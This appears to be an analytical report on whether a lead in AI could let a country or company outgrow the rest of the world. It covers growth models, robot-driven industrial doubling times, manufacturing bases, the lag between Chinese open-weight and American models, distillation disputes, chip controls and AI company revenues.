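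Britain tried and failed to keep its early industrial technology at home, but Kokotajlo thinks a whole economy leaks far more than an AI project does. A project can also run on investors' money for years, as DeepMind did, without selling a product that rivals could study.

Kokotajlo later found a mistake in this argument. If everyone innovates ten times as fast, a project needs ten times as many secret ideas to stay three years ahead. He compares the leader and the follower to two cars accelerating onto a motorway three seconds apart. The distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays the same. Public ideas speed up both projects, so if most new ideas are public, the gap in time shrinks. A leader would therefore have to produce a large part of the world's progress by itself to keep a long lead.

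Kokotajlo and Davidson took up the question again in 2025. Davidson argued that followers would have AI too. If AI made invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, since a copyist starts with a finished product and other clues. Kokotajlo answered that this holds only if the follower's AI is about as good as the leader's. A country six months behind during an intelligence explosion might have AI that did research only a hundredth as fast, and any product it copied would be obsolete by the time it finished. He also expected leaks to stop, because AI systems would replace the people who knew the secrets.

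Davidson grants that copying might well be too slow during the explosion, but he expects the explosion to hit limits, after which the follower's AI would become roughly as good as the leader's. If building the robots and factories of the new economy then took many years, the follower would have time to catch up. Kokotajlo thinks this building would overlap with the explosion, and that a leader could own more than half of the world's useful industry within months.

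The dispute therefore depends largely on how fast machines can multiply. Davidson estimated in his essay that physical capital would double about once a year just after AGI, though he later thought that the more powerful AI available after an explosion could speed this up. At one doubling a year, a country with a quarter of the world's machines and factories would need about 19 months to match everyone else, even if everyone else built nothing. That is much longer than a six-month lead. If the doubling time were one month, it would need less than seven weeks, and Kokotajlo would probably be right.

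### How a fixed delay becomes a growing gap

Ord's point about AI capability also applies to economic output. A follower can stay the same number of years behind the leader while the gap in output grows. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) gives a historical example. In 1800, income per person in Britain was about five times that in Mali. The ratio is now about 25, because Mali benefited from industrial technology much later than Britain did.

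*Catch-up growth after AI* (Latham-Proença, 2026) models the same process for AI. As machines become cheaper, firms hand them a growing share of the economy's tasks, and growth speeds up. Poorer countries follow the same path some years later, because capital, reliable electricity and skilled managers are scarcer there and low wages make automation less worthwhile. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker in Seattle who earns $65,000, but loses money if it replaces one in Lilongwe, Malawi, who earns $2,000. If the cost of machines halves every three years, a country where machines are ten times as expensive relative to labour will automate about ten years later.

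A ten-year lead makes a country about 22% richer than its follower if both grow at 2% a year, and more than five times as rich if both grow at 18%. In the central scenario, rich economies take 15 years to automate fully and reach 18% growth, with poorer countries ten years behind. By the time the poorer countries have also automated, their average income is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. The gap then stops widening because both groups are growing at the same rate. It would continue to widen only if growth kept accelerating, as in Davidson's formula.

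The main contenders in AI are much closer together than Britain and Mali. If two countries followed the same growth path six months apart, and output doubled every year, the leader's output would be about 41% higher. For a six-month delay to produce a hundredfold gap, output would have to double about every four weeks.

### Could a leader make its advantage permanent in space?

Even a very large lead might not last, because technology may eventually reach its limits, and followers could then copy everything the leader knew. Forethought's essay suggests that the leader could stay ahead by claiming unowned resources before then, especially in space. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest would have far more energy than everyone else combined.

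Davidson is unsure whether being first would let a country take more than its share of the solar system. A country with 60% of world output might be able to claim only 60% of it, particularly if others realised what was at stake and raced to claim their own part. But it might take nearly everything, either because early arrivals have a decisive advantage or because it had persuaded other countries that it would leave them alone.

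His argument for permanence doesn't require the leader to take everything. Suppose a country temporarily produces 90% of world output and claims 90% of the solar system's resources. When other countries catch up in technology, they will have equally good machines but only a tenth of the energy and materials, so the leader will keep its 90%.

An industry in space could preserve a country's dominance, but the country would have to achieve dominance some other way first. It would also have to build that industry before its lead ran out, and then stop latecomers from taking a share. Stopping them might require force, which Davidson deliberately leaves out of his argument.

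### Why most economists expect slower growth

Everything so far assumes that AGI would sharply accelerate growth. As Davidson acknowledges, most economists don't expect this. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, AI specialists and successful forecasters between October 2025 and February 2026. The median economist expected the American economy to grow by 2.5% a year around both 2030 and 2050. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the economists' median forecast for growth around 2050 rose to only 3.5%, compared with 5.3% among AI specialists.

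These conditional forecasts are the most useful here because they don't depend on whether economists have underestimated AI. Karger and colleagues found that the experts disagreed mainly about how very capable AI would affect the economy, and less about how soon it would arrive. Those who expected modest growth pointed to slow adoption, ageing populations, government policy, infrastructure shortages and the record of earlier technologies. However, the final sample had only 69 economists, and the scenario stops short of the complete automation that Davidson assumes.

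In *Past Automation and Future A.I*, the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026) give the most developed argument for expecting slow growth. They argue that production depends on many tasks that cannot easily replace one another. A house still needs wiring even if the architect's drawings become very cheap. Tasks that remain slow and expensive are "weak links" that limit what the whole economy can produce.

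Suppose AI could do an unlimited amount of some set of tasks, and that those tasks now account for a share s of the economy. Output would then be multiplied by

**(1 / (1 − s))^(σ / (1 − σ))**

σ (sigma) measures how easily more of one task can make up for less of another. A value below one means that every task is essential. Jones and Tonetti use 0.3 and estimate that cognitive work accounts for a third of GDP. With those figures, unlimited cognitive work would raise output by only about 18%. But the gain would be 50% if σ were 0.5, and output would more than triple if σ were 0.75.

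Computing offers a precedent for this view. Jones (2026) points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that a phone now has about 100 million times as many transistors as a computer of the early 1970s. Yet American income per person has kept growing at about 2% a year, much as it did before computers.

In Davidson's argument, research makes growth accelerate, but weak links can hold back research too. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, a paper from Anthropic's research institute, model the American economy up to 2030. In their extreme scenario, AI does almost half of today's cognitive work by then, and growth reaches 15% a year. Nearly all of this growth comes from automating production. Faster research adds less than 1% to labour productivity, because research still depends on physical tasks. Korinek and colleagues regard the effect on research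 as a lower bound, because the model leaves out some ways research and automation could reinforce each other.

Growth could still explode if machines eventually do everything. When Jones and Tonetti assume that automation continues at its historical pace, growth rises to just 2.5% by 2075. When they assume that all machines improve as fast as computers have, growth explodes around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need a person. They suggest that people will probably keep doing some jobs for decades, such as teaching kindergarten or caring for dementia patients at night.

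Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a post on a personal blog, disputes that timing. It predicts that robots will match people at general physical work by about 2030, leaving bottlenecks such as energy. It expects growth of at least 30% a year by 2040, compared with 13% in Jones's fastest scenario. Some economists also expect very fast growth eventually. Trammell (2025) thinks sufficiently advanced AI would probably push world growth above 10% a year, the fastest rate any country has sustained while catching up with richer ones.

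Jones and his critics agree that output could grow explosively once machines do all the essential work. They disagree about how long the last human tasks will take to automate, which probably depends more on progress in robotics than in chatbots. If automating those tasks takes decades, the leader's AI will have spread to other countries long before growth is fast enough for a small lead to matter.

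At the growth rates most economists expect, no country would come close to outgrowing the rest of the world. Suppose the United States alone grew by 3.5% a year, the economists' forecast for very capable AI, while everyone else grew by 2.5%. After 25 years, its share of world output would have risen from 25% to about 30%. Even if it grew by 15% a year while the others grew by 2.5%, it would need more than nine years to produce half of world output, and its rivals would have to fail to copy the source of its growth throughout that time.

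## Would a lead in AI bring a lead in manufacturing?

An AI system that could do every office job still couldn't make a car by itself. It would need a site, machine tools, steel, electricity and, until robots improve, people to assemble the car. A country could therefore lead in AI while most of the world's goods were made elsewhere. How long that lasted would depend on how fast AI could build new industry and who owned the existing industry.

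### What AI would still need

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, considers what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and everyone wanted to buy them. Factories made only about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025. With unlimited money, a new factory would take six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries, although a Western firm could convert an existing car plant in six to ten months.

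The factories would then need parts. A humanoid robot contains 20 to 40 reducers, the gears that slow a motor's output to give it enough force to lift a limb. The world currently makes enough reducers for about 500,000 humanoids a year, assuming no other industry uses any.

If demand surged at the end of 2027, Denain and Rivière think factories could plausibly be making five to ten million humanoids a year by the end of 2030. Ten million robots working around the clock at a human pace would do as much work as about 44 million people, but billions of people do physical work. They assume that human engineers run the expansion and leave out robots that build robots, so with very capable AI, production might grow faster than they estimate. Even so, AGI would probably depend on people for physical work for some years, and countries with factories and trained workers would have something the AI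 leader needed.

### From human workers to robots that build robots

Davidson and Hadshar (2025), in *The Industrial Explosion*, expect AI to transform industry in stages. At first, AI would direct human workers and run the firms that employ them. Davidson and Hadshar estimate that better-directed workers could double output and better-run firms could triple it, based on studies of how much the best workers and firms outperform average ones. The combined sixfold gain would come only once. Robots would then take over the physical work, including making more robots, and industry could grow without more people. Much later, machines might build things atom by atom.

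In the robot stage, the doubling time determines how much a head start is worth. One of Davidson and Hadshar's calculations gives five months, but doubling that fast would require building factories in weeks. After accounting for the cost of building so quickly and the savings from having AI do the engineering, they estimate about a year. They expect the first doublings in practice to take a few years at most, and note that production of solar panels, smartphones and electric cars has doubled about every two years.

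Davidson and Hadshar also think the doubling time could eventually fall to days or even hours, as costs fell with experience. They extrapolate from fewer than 100,000 humanoid robots to 100 trillion, or about 12,000 for every person alive. They acknowledge that factories or infrastructure might improve more slowly than robots and limit overall growth. In any case, the early doublings matter more in a contest between countries, because a rival's AI may have caught up before the later ones.

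Damon Binder of Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, reaches a similar figure with a different method in *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He combines the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other, with data on each industry's buildings and machines to calculate how fast an economy could double in size if it reinvested everything it made. In the simplest case, factories worth $100 that produced new factories at a rate of $60 a year, after wear and tear, would double in a little over a year.

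Binder assumes today's production methods, but with robots and AI replacing every worker. Including more of the obstacles in the calculation lengthens the doubling time.

| What the calculation includes | Doubling time at today's factory hours | Doubling time with factories staffed around the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Plus the cost of robots and computing | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
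| Plus costlier mining and a switch from fossil fuels | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Plus delays in building and installing equipment | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| Plus ordinary consumption | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

Consumption makes the largest difference to how fast robots multiply. Replying to readers of the Forethought essay, Davidson also says that people now consume about 80% of output, and that if this continued, robots would multiply at a fifth of the rate the essay estimates. Binder expects countries and companies to reinvest much more than the remaining 20%, because those that didn't would fall behind.

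Today's economy is also badly suited to copying itself. According to *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026), machinery would make up about 17% of output and primary metals about 7% in the economy that could grow fastest, compared with 1.1% and 0.6% in the United States now. The paper estimates that after full automation, American electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. A country that already made a lot of machine tools and steel would presumably have less rebuilding to do.

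One reader of these essays objected that a solar panel takes one to four years to collect as much energy as its manufacture used, so a solar-powered factory could hardly copy itself in weeks. Another replied that this is a limit of present panels and not a law of physics, since duckweed can double in a day or two. Binder's own figures suggest that clean energy would slow growth without stopping it. With factories staffed around the clock, the economy would double in about 1.5 years on solar power and batteries, or 1.4 years on nuclear power, not counting building delays and consumption.

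Computing could be a more serious obstacle. Binder, replying to readers as djbinder, doubts that chip-making would limit growth, but accepts that growth could slow greatly for a time if computing cost a thousand times more than assumed.

Binder also answers Jones and Tonetti's argument about weak links. If people still had to do one task in twenty, the workers freed from the other nineteen could take it on, and production could grow twentyfold before it ran short of people. That works if a former accountant can learn the remaining task and lives near the factory that needs it, but less well if the task takes years of training.

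The larger doubt is whether full automation will happen at all. Someone who reposted Moorhouse's podcast interview with Binder, *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), commented that Binder had shown that an industrial explosion was possible but had said very little about how likely it was. This seems fair, since the tables show what factories could do without workers but contain no evidence about when robots will be good enough to replace the workers.

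If the early doublings do take one to three years, a head start in AI gives a smaller advantage in manufacturing than in software. Binder writes that a two-year head start would mean four times the production, which holds if both countries start with equal production and double it every year. If doubling took three years, the same head start would mean only about 60% more production, and the countries in question do not start equal.

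### Where the factories are now

China has by far the largest industrial base. In 2023 it produced a little under 30% of the world's manufacturing output by value, and the United States about a sixth, according to the World Bank. China also generated about 10,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, compared with about 4,400 in the United States, according to the energy think tank Ember. If American generation doubled in four years, as in Binder's estimate, it would still be less than what China generated in 2024.

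The gap in robots is wider. Factories in China installed 354,000 robots in 2025, or 59% of the world total, according to *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (2026) by the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), an industry body. The United States came second with almost 38,500, followed by Japan with about 36,200, South Korea with 30,000 and Germany with just under 25,000. Together, those four countries installed little more than a third as many as China.

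In 2024, the latest year with national figures, China had 2,027,000 robots at work (China Daily, 2025) and the United States had 393,700 (Control Design, *US lags behind China in factory robot deployment*, 2025). Both figures come from the IFR.

China's lead comes more from the size of its industry than from how automated it is. According to the IFR, China has 166 robots per 10,000 employees, fewer than the United States, which ranks eighth in the world, and South Korea, which has 1,220. Most of these robots are arms that repeat a programmed movement, and they could not replace a worker who moves between tasks.

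The robot count is more useful as a sign of who can make and install robots at scale. Chinese manufacturers supplied 55% of the robots installed in China in 2025. Popa (2026) reports in *'Europe is moving ahead more slowly'* that China's metal and machinery firms installed 78,700 robots, 44% more than the year before. These firms make much of what an expanding industrial economy would need. Denain and Rivière add that China's parts suppliers, robot makers and customers are close together, which lets them improve designs much faster than their scattered Japanese competitors.

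### Who would make the goods, and who would profit?

Davidson expects most manufacturing after AGI to take place outside the United States, even if American companies have a big lead in AI. In the Forethought essay on outgrowing the world, he argues that plentiful cognitive work makes factories, materials and manual workers more valuable, and most of these are in other countries. For example, German workers might use American AI to learn how to build robots with the machines they already have. Those robots would then build the next generation in Germany, so manufacturing would tend to stay outside the United States.

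Arithmetic supports him on that last point. If American industry started with a sixth of the world's production and doubled every ten months, while everyone else's doubled every twelve, it would take almost 12 years to reach half of the world's production. The starting shares would matter much less if the leader could grow several times faster than the others, or if it kept its AI at home.

Keeping it at home would cost American companies much of their revenue, and foreign factories might turn to Chinese AI instead.

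The country that makes goods doesn't necessarily keep the income from them. Suppose AI raises the value a German factory adds each year from €100 million to €300 million, and costs its supplier €10 million a year to run. If several suppliers compete, the price will fall towards €10 million and the factory will keep most of the gain. A monopoly supplier could charge almost the full €200 million increase. Germany would still have the factory and could tax it, but most of the new income would go to the country that owned the AI.

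Davidson raises the possibility that American companies could then use such profits to buy most of the world's physical capital. They would own both the AI and the factories, wherever the factories were. They might also tell their AI not to help customers copy the technology.

The weak point in this counter-case is its assumption that the leading AI company has a monopoly. No AI company has one now, so a factory owner has alternatives. Some manufacturers also have monopolies of their own. ASML, for example, could refuse a bad offer from the leading AI company, wait six months, and deal with the runner-up.

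Buying the world's factories would also take a long time. Davidson puts the world's productive physical capital at about $400 trillion. A monopolist that collected $10 trillion a year, a little under a tenth of world output, would need 20 years to buy half of that capital at today's prices. Owners who expected AI to make their factories far more valuable would be unlikely to sell at those prices.

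### If different countries lead in AI and manufacturing

In Forethought's podcast *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and the philosopher Will MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian states could lose the race to AGI but still come to dominate industry. China seems to be preparing for something like this. Its five-year plan for 2026 to 2030 directs AI research towards physical uses, with robots as a main source of growth, according to IFR's *China Makes AI-powered Robots Core of National Strategy* (2026).

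Suppose the United States automates its industry first, and that only the number of robots matters. China has about five times as many robots. If the number doubled every year in both countries, the United States would need a head start of about two years and four months to draw level. If better AI let the number of American robots double every six months while China's doubled every year, catching up would also take about two years and four months. A six-month lead in AI would not be enough in either case.

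This comparison is crude because today's robots differ so much from the ones that would matter. An AI leader might skip today's robots entirely by designing better ones, as Kokotajlo would expect. But the fivefold gap in robots is a reason not to assume that a lead in AI will automatically bring a lead in manufacturing.

China would also want better AI and chips, which the United States already restricts, and American firms would want Chinese motors, gears and machine tools. If neither country would trade, the United States would need its allies' factories. A deal with Japan, South Korea and Germany would make up some of the shortfall, but those countries could then ask for a share of the income.

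### Can a leader keep what it learns by producing?

Manufacturers get better with practice, so a country that makes more robots should learn to make them more cheaply. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow measured this effect in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), using data on seven generations of memory chips from 1974 to 1992. On average, costs fell by about 20% each time a firm's cumulative output doubled.

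They also measured how much of the learning reached other firms. A firm learned about three times as much from making an extra chip itself as from a competitor making one. Learning spread between firms in different countries as easily as between firms in the same country.

These spillovers make a leader's cost advantage much smaller. Suppose one firm has made eight million chips and its only rival has made one million. If neither learned from the other, the rival's costs would be 95% higher than the leader's. If each firm learned a third as much from a chip the other made as from one of its own, the rival would have the equivalent of about 3.7 million chips' experience, and its costs would be only 30% higher. In an industry with many producers, a newcomer could get most of its experience from the others.

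Irwin and Klenow found that little of what a firm learned from making one generation of memory chips carried over to the next, so a leading firm had to earn much of its advantage again with each generation. If robots changed as quickly as memory chips did, production experience would help a leader with each model but would not give it a permanent advantage.

This would help rivals catch up with an AI leader that had moved into manufacturing. But if China leads in manufacturing and the United States in AI, it would also help American firms learn from Chinese factories.

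AI could change these figures. Davidson suggests that a superintelligent system might learn ten times as much as people do from each robot it made, and so reach a given cost with a tenth of the production. That could cancel China's advantage in experience, at least until China had similar AI, but the United States would still have to build the factories. AI might also help a company keep what it learns from its competitors' hands, because engineers take their knowledge to new employers, while a single AI model could run factories in a dozen countries and report every improvement to its owner. The memory-chip evidence comes from an industry run by people, so the amount of knowledge that leaks could be different in one run by AI.

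### Could one company do it alone?

Davidson also considers whether a single company could outgrow the rest of the world. It would need a monopoly on the best AI, which it might win through a burst of automated research and then protect by buying most of the world's computing power. It would also have to build more physical capital than everyone else combined before any rival caught up.

He generously supposes that the company acquires $1 trillion of capital and then has nine months left to expand it. If the capital doubled every month, the company would end up with $512 trillion, more than the $400 trillion in the rest of the world. The result depends almost entirely on the doubling time.

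| Doubling time | Capital after nine months |
|---|---|
| 1 month | $512 trillion |
| 2 months | $23 trillion |
| 6 months | $2.8 trillion |
| 1 year | $1.7 trillion |

Even if the company doubled every two months, it would have less than 6% of what everyone else had. If it doubled every year, it would need more than eight and a half years to pass $400 trillion, even if nobody else built anything in the meantime.

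The company might not need to match all $400 trillion of the world's capital, since houses and shops don't make robots. But even if it only had to match a tenth of that, it would have to double its own capital about every seven weeks. Binder's fastest case, in which labour is free and every factory runs every hour of the week, has a doubling time of six months.

Davidson at first thought monthly doubling was unlikely, but he finds it more plausible with the stronger AI that would follow an intelligence explosion. The company would still have to keep its monopoly and prevent its own government from intervening throughout. A government that saw a private company gain that much industrial power would have strong security reasons to intervene.

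## How long do leads in AI last now, and who profits from them?

A company could outgrow the world only if its lead in AI lasted long enough to build on. In 2026, the leading companies were only months ahead of their followers. They earned far more than their followers but spent enormous sums to stay ahead.

### How far behind are the followers?

A follower's lag is usually measured as the time since a leading model first reached the follower's current score. For example, Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot, came out in April 2026 and scored 152 on Epoch AI's capabilities index. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153. Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones between January and May 2026, compared with the three months it had estimated in October 2025. Since the best open-weight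 models are now Chinese, these figures also roughly indicate the gap between China and the United States.

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag by a different method. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, and judged it about eight months behind the American frontier. CAISI treats models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ (theta), each question has a difficulty δ (delta), and the chance of a correct answer is

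**1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))**

CAISI estimates each model's ability and each question's difficulty by fitting them to the results of 35 models on 16 benchmarks. A model has a 50% chance of correctly answering a question whose difficulty equals its ability. By these estimates, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has about a 93% chance of solving a task that V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving.

DeepSeek's own results made V4 Pro look only two months behind. Much of the disagreement between estimates comes from the choice of tests. On problems from a published mathematics contest, V4 Pro scored 97% and GPT-5.5 scored 100%. On a private CAISI test of rewriting software in another programming language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a similar split. Developers can train for tests they have seen, and published questions can end up in training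 data, so the longer lags probably better reflect performance on unfamiliar work.

The British government's AI Security Institute found that two Chinese models lagged by four and five months on 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks. In 2025 it had found lags of six to ten months. But Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the cybersecurity lag at six to seven months in October 2026.

| Measured by | What was compared | Lag |
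|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, many benchmarks | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and closed models, cybersecurity | 6–7 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five subjects | 8 months |
| UK AISI | Two Chinese models and the frontier, narrow cyber tasks | 4–5 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, public benchmarks | 4–6 months |
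| *How far behind are open models?* | Open and closed models, private benchmarks | 8–10 months |

The gap can be larger on longer tasks. In July 2026, British and American government testers asked Moonshot's newer model, Kimi K3, to carry out a 32-step attack on a simulated company network. On average it reached step 17, while the best American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

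A short lag doesn't always mean that a follower is close to the leader's current ability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the example of GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. In June 2026 it scored 51 on an index of difficult tests, matching a closed model released 3.4 months earlier. By then, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 60.

### How DeepSeek caught up with o1

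OpenAI previewed its reasoning model o1 on 12 September 2024. DeepSeek released R1, which roughly matched o1 in mathematics and programming, on 20 January 2025, a little over four months later.

OpenAI's announcement gave rivals more than the graph that Forethought mentions. OpenAI explained that it had used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, to teach o1 to work through problems in a long series of steps. Performance also rose with more of this training. Rivals choosing between lines of research now knew that this one worked. OpenAI kept the training details private and showed users only a summary of o1's reasoning, partly to protect its competitive advantage.

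DeepSeek followed the same general approach, but much of the method was its own. It had published the training algorithm it used in February 2024, seven months before OpenAI announced o1. Its paper on R1 describes giving an existing model problems with answers that a program could check, and rewarding correct answers. At first DeepSeek used no human examples of reasoning, and the model's score on a difficult American mathematics contest rose from 15.6% to 71%. For the finished R1, it added some worked examples and further rounds of training.

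DeepSeek may also have learned from OpenAI's models directly. OpenAI said in January 2025 that it had evidence of distillation. DeepSeek later denied doing this deliberately, but acknowledged that web pages in its training data contained answers from OpenAI's models. OpenAI didn't show users o1's full reasoning, so DeepSeek couldn't have collected it just by using the model.

R1 also cost about a thirtieth as much as o1, according to Epoch AI. DeepSeek released the weights and described the method, which made catching up easier for the next follower than it had been for DeepSeek. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) reports that American technology shares lost $1 trillion in value.

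R1 brought Chinese models close to parity with American ones, but the gap widened again within the year. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* (2026), from the American think tank SCSP, uses Epoch's index to compare the best models from each country. The gap fell from about 26 points in September 2023 to about 3 when R1 came out, then grew to about 9 by November 2025.

R1 did not by itself close the gaps in deployment and infrastructure, which Sytsma separates from the gap in capability. Private investment in AI in 2024 was $109 billion in the United States and $9.3 billion in China, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *AI's Economic Winners*, although the Chinese figure leaves out heavy government spending. A lead in models hasn't guaranteed wide use either. The United States ranked 24th in the share of people using generative AI in late 2025, well behind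 Singapore and the United Arab Emirates.

### Learning from a rival's answers

Distillation offers followers a shortcut. A company that trains its model on a stronger model's answers to a million programming questions pays for the answers but avoids much of the research behind them. Developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller ones, but the practice is disputed when a company uses false accounts to distil a competitor's model. SCSP describes a trade in "transfer stations", intermediaries that pass requests to American models while hiding who sent them.

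By June 2026, Anthropic had accused four Chinese companies of conducting at least 44.8 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 49,000 fraudulent accounts. It attributed more than 28.8 million exchanges over about six weeks to operators affiliated with Alibaba, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek. MiniMax, another of the four, reportedly switched nearly half of its traffic to a new Claude model within a day of the model's release.

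The accusations grew in September. Anthropic linked more than 23 million exchanges to Moonshot, and OpenAI accused users connected with Moonshot of trying to extract its models' hidden reasoning, according to *Moonshot reportedly turns to Google and Meta models for distillation* (Constantin, 2026). Anthropic put the total number of suspicious exchanges at nearly 200 million, according to the Taiwanese news report *路透：算力禁令加防蒸餾 中國AI模型延期* (陳, 2026). Moonshot had said in July that Kimi K3's performance came from its own improvements to the model's design.

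Anthropic produced these counts itself, and it has an interest in the outcome. In July it was urging the US government to tighten export controls (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*). Even an accurate count wouldn't show how much the answers improved anyone's model. SCSP accepts that Chinese companies have made real engineering advances and that test scores cannot separate these from the effects of distillation.

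Followers reportedly slowed down when distillation got harder, which is better evidence and suggests that it had been saving them a good deal of time. Z.ai missed the planned November 2026 release of its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, partly because American safeguards had become more effective, according to a source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Moonshot's work slowed too, and it reportedly began distilling models from Google and Meta instead. These accounts rest on anonymous sources.

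Moonshot's reported switch also suggests that a leader can't close this channel alone. If Anthropic blocks a follower, the follower can learn from a slightly weaker American model. All the leading companies would have to block the follower, even though they compete for customers.

Distillation affects how far a follower can get as well as how fast. In *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) separate the abilities Chinese companies develop themselves from those they derive from the United States. They argue that the important question is how the gap would change if American companies slowed down. A follower that relied mainly on distillation would soon run out of better answers to copy, while one with strong research of its own could keep improving and overtake them.

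### What the shortage of chips does

Chinese companies have often got around American chip controls by renting computing power in other countries. Nvidia chips abroad were reportedly crucial to the development of Kimi K3, according to KIberblick's *GLM-5.5 und Kimi K4 kommen wohl später* (2026), a German news report. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 is meant to stop this. Anyone supplying American chips to a foreign data centre now needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese companies more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 chips provide. Leading developers train their models on many thousands of these chips.

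Moonshot is especially exposed because it rents computing abroad. 陳 reports that it has cancelled a $150 million deal for computing in Indonesia. If it lost all its foreign computing, the time between its major releases could grow from six months to a year or more, which would delay its next model, Kimi K4, until about mid-2027. Even if each new model were still as close to the frontier on the day of release, Moonshot's average lag would grow by about three months, because each model would go out of date for longer before the next one replaced it.

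The shortage affects larger companies too. Tencent has said its next model will be late, and Alibaba expects its cloud business to grow more slowly until 2028, according to EconoTimes' *Chinese AI model development slows as US chip curbs tighten* (2026).

Chinese chips can't yet fill the gap. Epoch AI estimated in *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026) that Huawei's data center in Inner Mongolia, one of China's largest, has about 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the largest in the world. China has abundant energy, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips are less energy-efficient. If the Chinese site doubled its capacity every year, it would take almost four years to reach Colossus 2's current capacity.

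Scarcity encourages followers to economise. Z.ai filled the gap left by GLM-5.5 with GLM-5.4, which has about 750 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. The company claims that a new design lets GLM-5.4 match models three or four times its size. It has also opened part of a data centre that uses Chinese chips. Controls may therefore slow followers now but give them stronger reasons to develop their own substitutes for the technology they can no longer buy.

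### Who earns the money?

The followers have come much closer to the leaders in capability than in revenue. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) rates that model as roughly equal to an American one released six months earlier. Yet Z.ai's revenue for all of 2025 was $105 million, while Anthropic took in $1.4 billion in the third quarter alone.

A year later, Anthropic's quarterly revenue had reached $17 billion, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...* (November 2026). A lead of a few months can evidently be worth a lot, because an engineering firm that pays its programmers $100 an hour may gladly spend a few dollars more on a model that makes fewer mistakes.

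But Anthropic had an operating loss of $567 million in that quarter, after an operating profit in the previous one. It blamed the loss mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, though most of this was an accounting charge on convertible notes, a form of debt that can turn into shares. Growth also slowed, from about 144% in the second quarter to about 47% in the third.

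Much of the money AI companies receive goes to their suppliers of computing. Anthropic disclosed about $895 billion in future spending commitments, mostly for computing and infrastructure. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also notes that demand for AI models' output appears to be growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. While that continues, owners of chips and data centres can charge high prices regardless of which model is best.

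An AI company can't charge high prices for the same capability for long. Cottier and colleagues at Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the price of reaching a given level of performance had been falling by a factor of 9 to 900 a year, depending on the task. Epoch AI has also found that models small enough to run on a home computer's graphics chip match the performance of the best models within a year. Leading companies also push prices down by selling cheaper versions of their own models. CAISI found that V4 Pro cost between 53% less and 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini, a small OpenAI model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark.

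In a November 2026 report, the Republican chairs of two House committees complained that American firms including Airbnb and DoorDash had adopted Chinese open-weight models because they were cheap, easy to adapt and worked well (The Record, *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*). The chairs warned that removing the models later would take years. If so, the switching costs that are supposed to protect a pioneer may instead protect its followers. The Chinese developers earn little when an American firm runs their models on its own computers, so most of the saving goes to the firm or its customers.

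OpenAI's early position didn't protect its market share either. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, estimated that OpenAI's share of business use of language models fell from 50% in late 2023 to 25% by mid-2025, while Anthropic, another American company, gained the most, rising from 12% to 32%.

### Are leads fading or compounding?

Short lags, falling prices and OpenAI's lost market share fit the view that leads fade. Revenue growth and the gap in computing better fit the view that leads last, since a company that earns more can buy more of the chips its rivals lack. But revenue doesn't yet cover the cost of this expansion. Anthropic's commitments equal about 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. To meet them, it will have to grow much larger or keep raising money from investors, who could lose confidence before revenue catches up.

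AI-assisted research could make leads compound faster. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents had completed about 46% of assigned research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. But none of the American leaders is pulling away in public models, which suggests that such help isn't yet widening the gaps between laboratories. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 on Epoch's index in November, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. The leading companies are all automating their research at once, so their gains may largely cancel out.

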